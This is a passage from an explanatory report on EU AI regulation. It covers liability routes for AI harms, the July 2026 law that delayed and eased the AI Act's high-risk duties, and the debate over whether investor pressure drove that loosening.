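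For physical harm, product liability law overlaps considerably with the abandoned directive. If a robotic lawnmower with faulty AI software injures a child, the family can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault. The law also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data. But a producer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for AI systems whose failures surprise even their developers. Parliament's research service also warned in a study that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might fall outside product liability law, as Kroet reported.

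The rejected job applicant cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It also excludes violations of personality rights, such as privacy and reputation, and damage to property used only for business. It applies to producers and others in the supply chain, so it does not normally cover an employer who misuses a sound product. The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims by any victim, including companies, for any type of damage that national law recognises, whether a developer or a user was at fault. Even on Voss's timetable, though, it would probably not have applied until 2028, because countries would have had two years to write it into national law.

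National courts therefore still decide these claims. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination still have recourse and that differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much. Frattone is less reassuring about access to evidence. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret, while in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against an automated system for assessing the risk of welfare fraud. The first claim was against a private company and the second against a government programme, so the cases are only a rough guide to how a job applicant would fare in either country.

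## How was the AI Act loosened, and do critics see governance yielding to investment?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months and eased several others. It kept the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some critics see these changes and InvestAI as part of one shift from governance to investment. Investors behind the €150 billion asked for lighter rules, but late technical standards explain much of the delay, and there is little evidence that the EU loosened the rules in exchange for investment.

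### From a consultation to a proposed delay

Two months after the Paris summit, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (European Commission, 2025) set out the Commission's AI programme across computing, data, industrial use, skills and regulation, including both InvestAI and the AI Act. The Commission called AI that complies with the Act "a selling point for European providers". It said the EU should in principle gain experience with the Act before considering new AI laws, and it promised a help desk for companies. But it also opened a consultation on where the Act was causing difficulties, partly to prepare for "possible simplification".

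The most pressing problem was the lack of harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write to accompany a law. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Standards set out how to meet these requirements and test the result, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, a company can still comply but has to work out for itself how to prove it.

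As the standards fell behind schedule, the idea of a pause spread. The Polish government drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law for the AI Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The EU had already used such a law to postpone companies' sustainability duties.

At the start of July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter asking von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the general-purpose model duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", but accepted that AI needed some regulation. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 signatories. The initiative's own list later grew to 58, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and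 the French AI company Mistral.

The Commission turned them down. On 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Five days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act (EDRi, *Open letter*, 2025). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wanted the Commission to enforce its rules instead of unravelling "hard-won legal protections for people". The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August.

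On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay after all, mainly for the duties on high-risk systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would tie the start of those duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. It would also lighten duties on staff training and registration, and give existing systems more time to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission estimated that the package could save businesses and administrations €297–433 million.

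The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, but Parliament and the Council identified several over the next seven months.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

National governments resisted parts of the proposal from the start. In January 2026 Cyprus, which was chairing Council meetings, drafted a compromise that reined the Commission in, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that several governments disliked letting the Commission trigger some duties early because they thought it would create legal uncertainty. Only Sweden fully backed the Commission's plan to let more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as health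 or ethnicity, to find bias in AI systems.

Parliament also preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45 and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These apps had become a political issue after a scandal involving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

Industrial AI caused an open conflict. The German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised at the Hanover trade fair to free it from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", but in April the Council refused to weaken those rules, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). A twelve-hour negotiating session failed at the end of the month. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) accused the centre-right EPP and Henna Virkkunen of stalling on orders from Merz and von der Leyen. The accusation comes from a rival party, though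 Merz had publicly stated what he wanted.

On 7 May, negotiators agreed to take machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act but to keep medical devices, toys and lifts in it. Germany had hoped for more but accepted the result, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

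| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | From 2 August 2026 | Start tied to standards or other support | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Start tied to standards or other support | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months | Four more months, to 2 December 2026 |
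| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Duty moves to the Commission and member states | Organisations must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems in high-risk areas that their developer judges not to be high-risk | Developer must register them | No registration | Developer must register them, with fewer details |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Developers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Developers and users of any AI system, under a looser test | Developers and users of any AI system, where strictly necessary |
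| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with matching AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

Much of the Act kept its original timetable. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists the existing bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as planned.

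### Did the changes weaken protection?

The Commission argued that its proposal would not lower protection because it did not change the substance of the high-risk requirements. The final law also leaves that substance largely intact. A developer of hiring software will still have to examine its training data for bias and allow for human oversight. But people have less protection during the delay, and part of that loss could be permanent.

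The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. When the EU postponed the start date, it also postponed the cut-off for this exemption. For example, under the original timetable, a company that started selling job-applicant screening software in January 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first day. Now it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting them, because selling a single copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same type and model.

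How much this matters will depend on how often developers redesign their systems and what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The late standards were a good reason for some delay. If the duties had started in August 2026, careful companies would have spent money on compliance methods that they might soon have had to replace. But the EU shares the blame for the problem. In April 2025 the Commission had promised that implementing measures would be ready in time, and many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) rejected any delay in July 2025, but keeping the original date would not have produced the missing standards.

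Late standards do not explain the package's other changes. Parliament and the Council softened employers' duty to teach staff about AI, which can be met without standards, because they thought the duty unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. This may spare harmless products from heavy duties, but it also gives manufacturers more room to argue that their products are harmless.

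The effect of the machinery exemption is harder to judge. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must offer protection consistent with the AI Act. If it does so fully and on time, workers will lose little protection. The Commission may also lift individual AI Act requirements for other products, but only where product law already protects people at least as well.

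The EU also tightened parts of the Act. Besides the new ban, it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A single regulator may be better able to deal with large technology companies than 27 national ones, provided it has enough staff. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

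On balance, the EU weakened the Act moderately, and many people had wanted it to go further. In April 2026 the software industry group BSA and other signatories of a joint statement called the proposal "an important step in the right direction" and asked for "a highly ambitious text". Parliament approved the final law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Almost two-thirds of the abstentions came from the conservative ECR and the far-right Patriots, according to figures in HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, both groups thought the simplification did not go far enough, as did the liberals of Renew, most of whom voted in favour.

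The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act. Most of The Left's members voted against the law, but 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported it. Both groups had welcomed the nudifier ban.

### Did investment drive the changes?

Open Future has made the most developed case that governance yielded to investment. Warso and Keseru describe the EU's move toward industrial policy as a turn from "frameworks" to "factories", which they say the Draghi report set off. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) puts more weight on the investors. She argues that they made their €150 billion pledge explicitly conditional on deregulation, and that the Commission used their support to strengthen the case for it.

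Warso borrows the phrase "inversion of conditionality" from the researcher Leevi Saari. Governments that subsidise companies usually attach conditions, such as creating jobs or sharing research. Saari argues that in EU AI policy, private financiers may instead set conditions for cooperating with the state, leaving elected politicians less freedom to decide.

The text that launched the pledge partly supports Warso. According to Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, the funds were ready to spend the money "when Europe succeeds" in creating a "competition-driven AI framework with viable investment opportunities". The initiative asked in the same text for a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", and General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) called it "paramount that we simplify regulations". So the investors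 publicly linked their money to lighter rules on the day von der Leyen welcomed their pledge in Paris. But they named no article of the AI Act and no deadline, and they did not say what they would do if the rules did not change.

The pledge and the pause letter overlap indirectly. The launch text named ten of the more than 20 funds behind the €150 billion, including Blackstone, KKR and EQT, and none of the ten signed the letter in its own name. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs General Catalyst's European business, signed for the EU AI Champions. The letter's 58 signatories also included 35 companies that had helped found the initiative in February, about half of its founding members. Most of these companies make or use AI, so they had their own reasons to want a pause, whether or not they expected money from the funds.

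The signatories also wanted a two-year delay but got 12 to 16 months, and they got no pause for general-purpose models, which some of them, such as Mistral, build. If the Commission had been trading looser rules for investment, it would have been odd to refuse the request publicly within days and then leave those models out of its proposal. The Commission also could not have bound Parliament or the Council to an offer it made to investors, and they rejected some of its other ideas.

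Other pressures were already pushing in the same direction. In November 2024, three months before the pledge, national leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In their letter, the Champions welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act, so that debate had begun before they wrote. In the final law, Parliament and the Council justified the delay to the high-risk rules by citing the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities, not a need to attract investment.

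Venture capital investment in Europe's AI companies rose to about $17.5 billion in 2025, from just over $10 billion the year before, Warso reports, although the EU had not yet changed the Act. If much of the pledged capital was coming anyway, as she suggests, the EU had little to gain by weakening its rules in return. Some investors may have expected the rules to loosen, so the increase does not prove that regulation was irrelevant to them. But the savings the Commission expected from its proposal equal only about 0.2–0.3% of the €150 billion, which is too little to decide where that money goes. Legal uncertainty may matter more to investors than the cost of compliance, but the Commission did not estimate how that uncertainty affects investment.

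Draghi and national governments had already argued for loosening the Act, and the delay in its standards supported their case. The investors probably strengthened it. The Commission wanted both lighter rules and more private capital, and announced them as parts of one programme, so it did not need a bargain with investors to pursue both.

Open Future has another objection, which does not depend on a bargain. It argues in EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026) that the EU increasingly makes AI policy through funding decisions, which the public can scrutinise less easily than legislation. Parliament and the Council amended the omnibus over several months, for example, and anyone can look up how each political group voted. Warso notes that it is much harder to find out how the Commission settled on gigafactories, or on roughly €20 billion for them.
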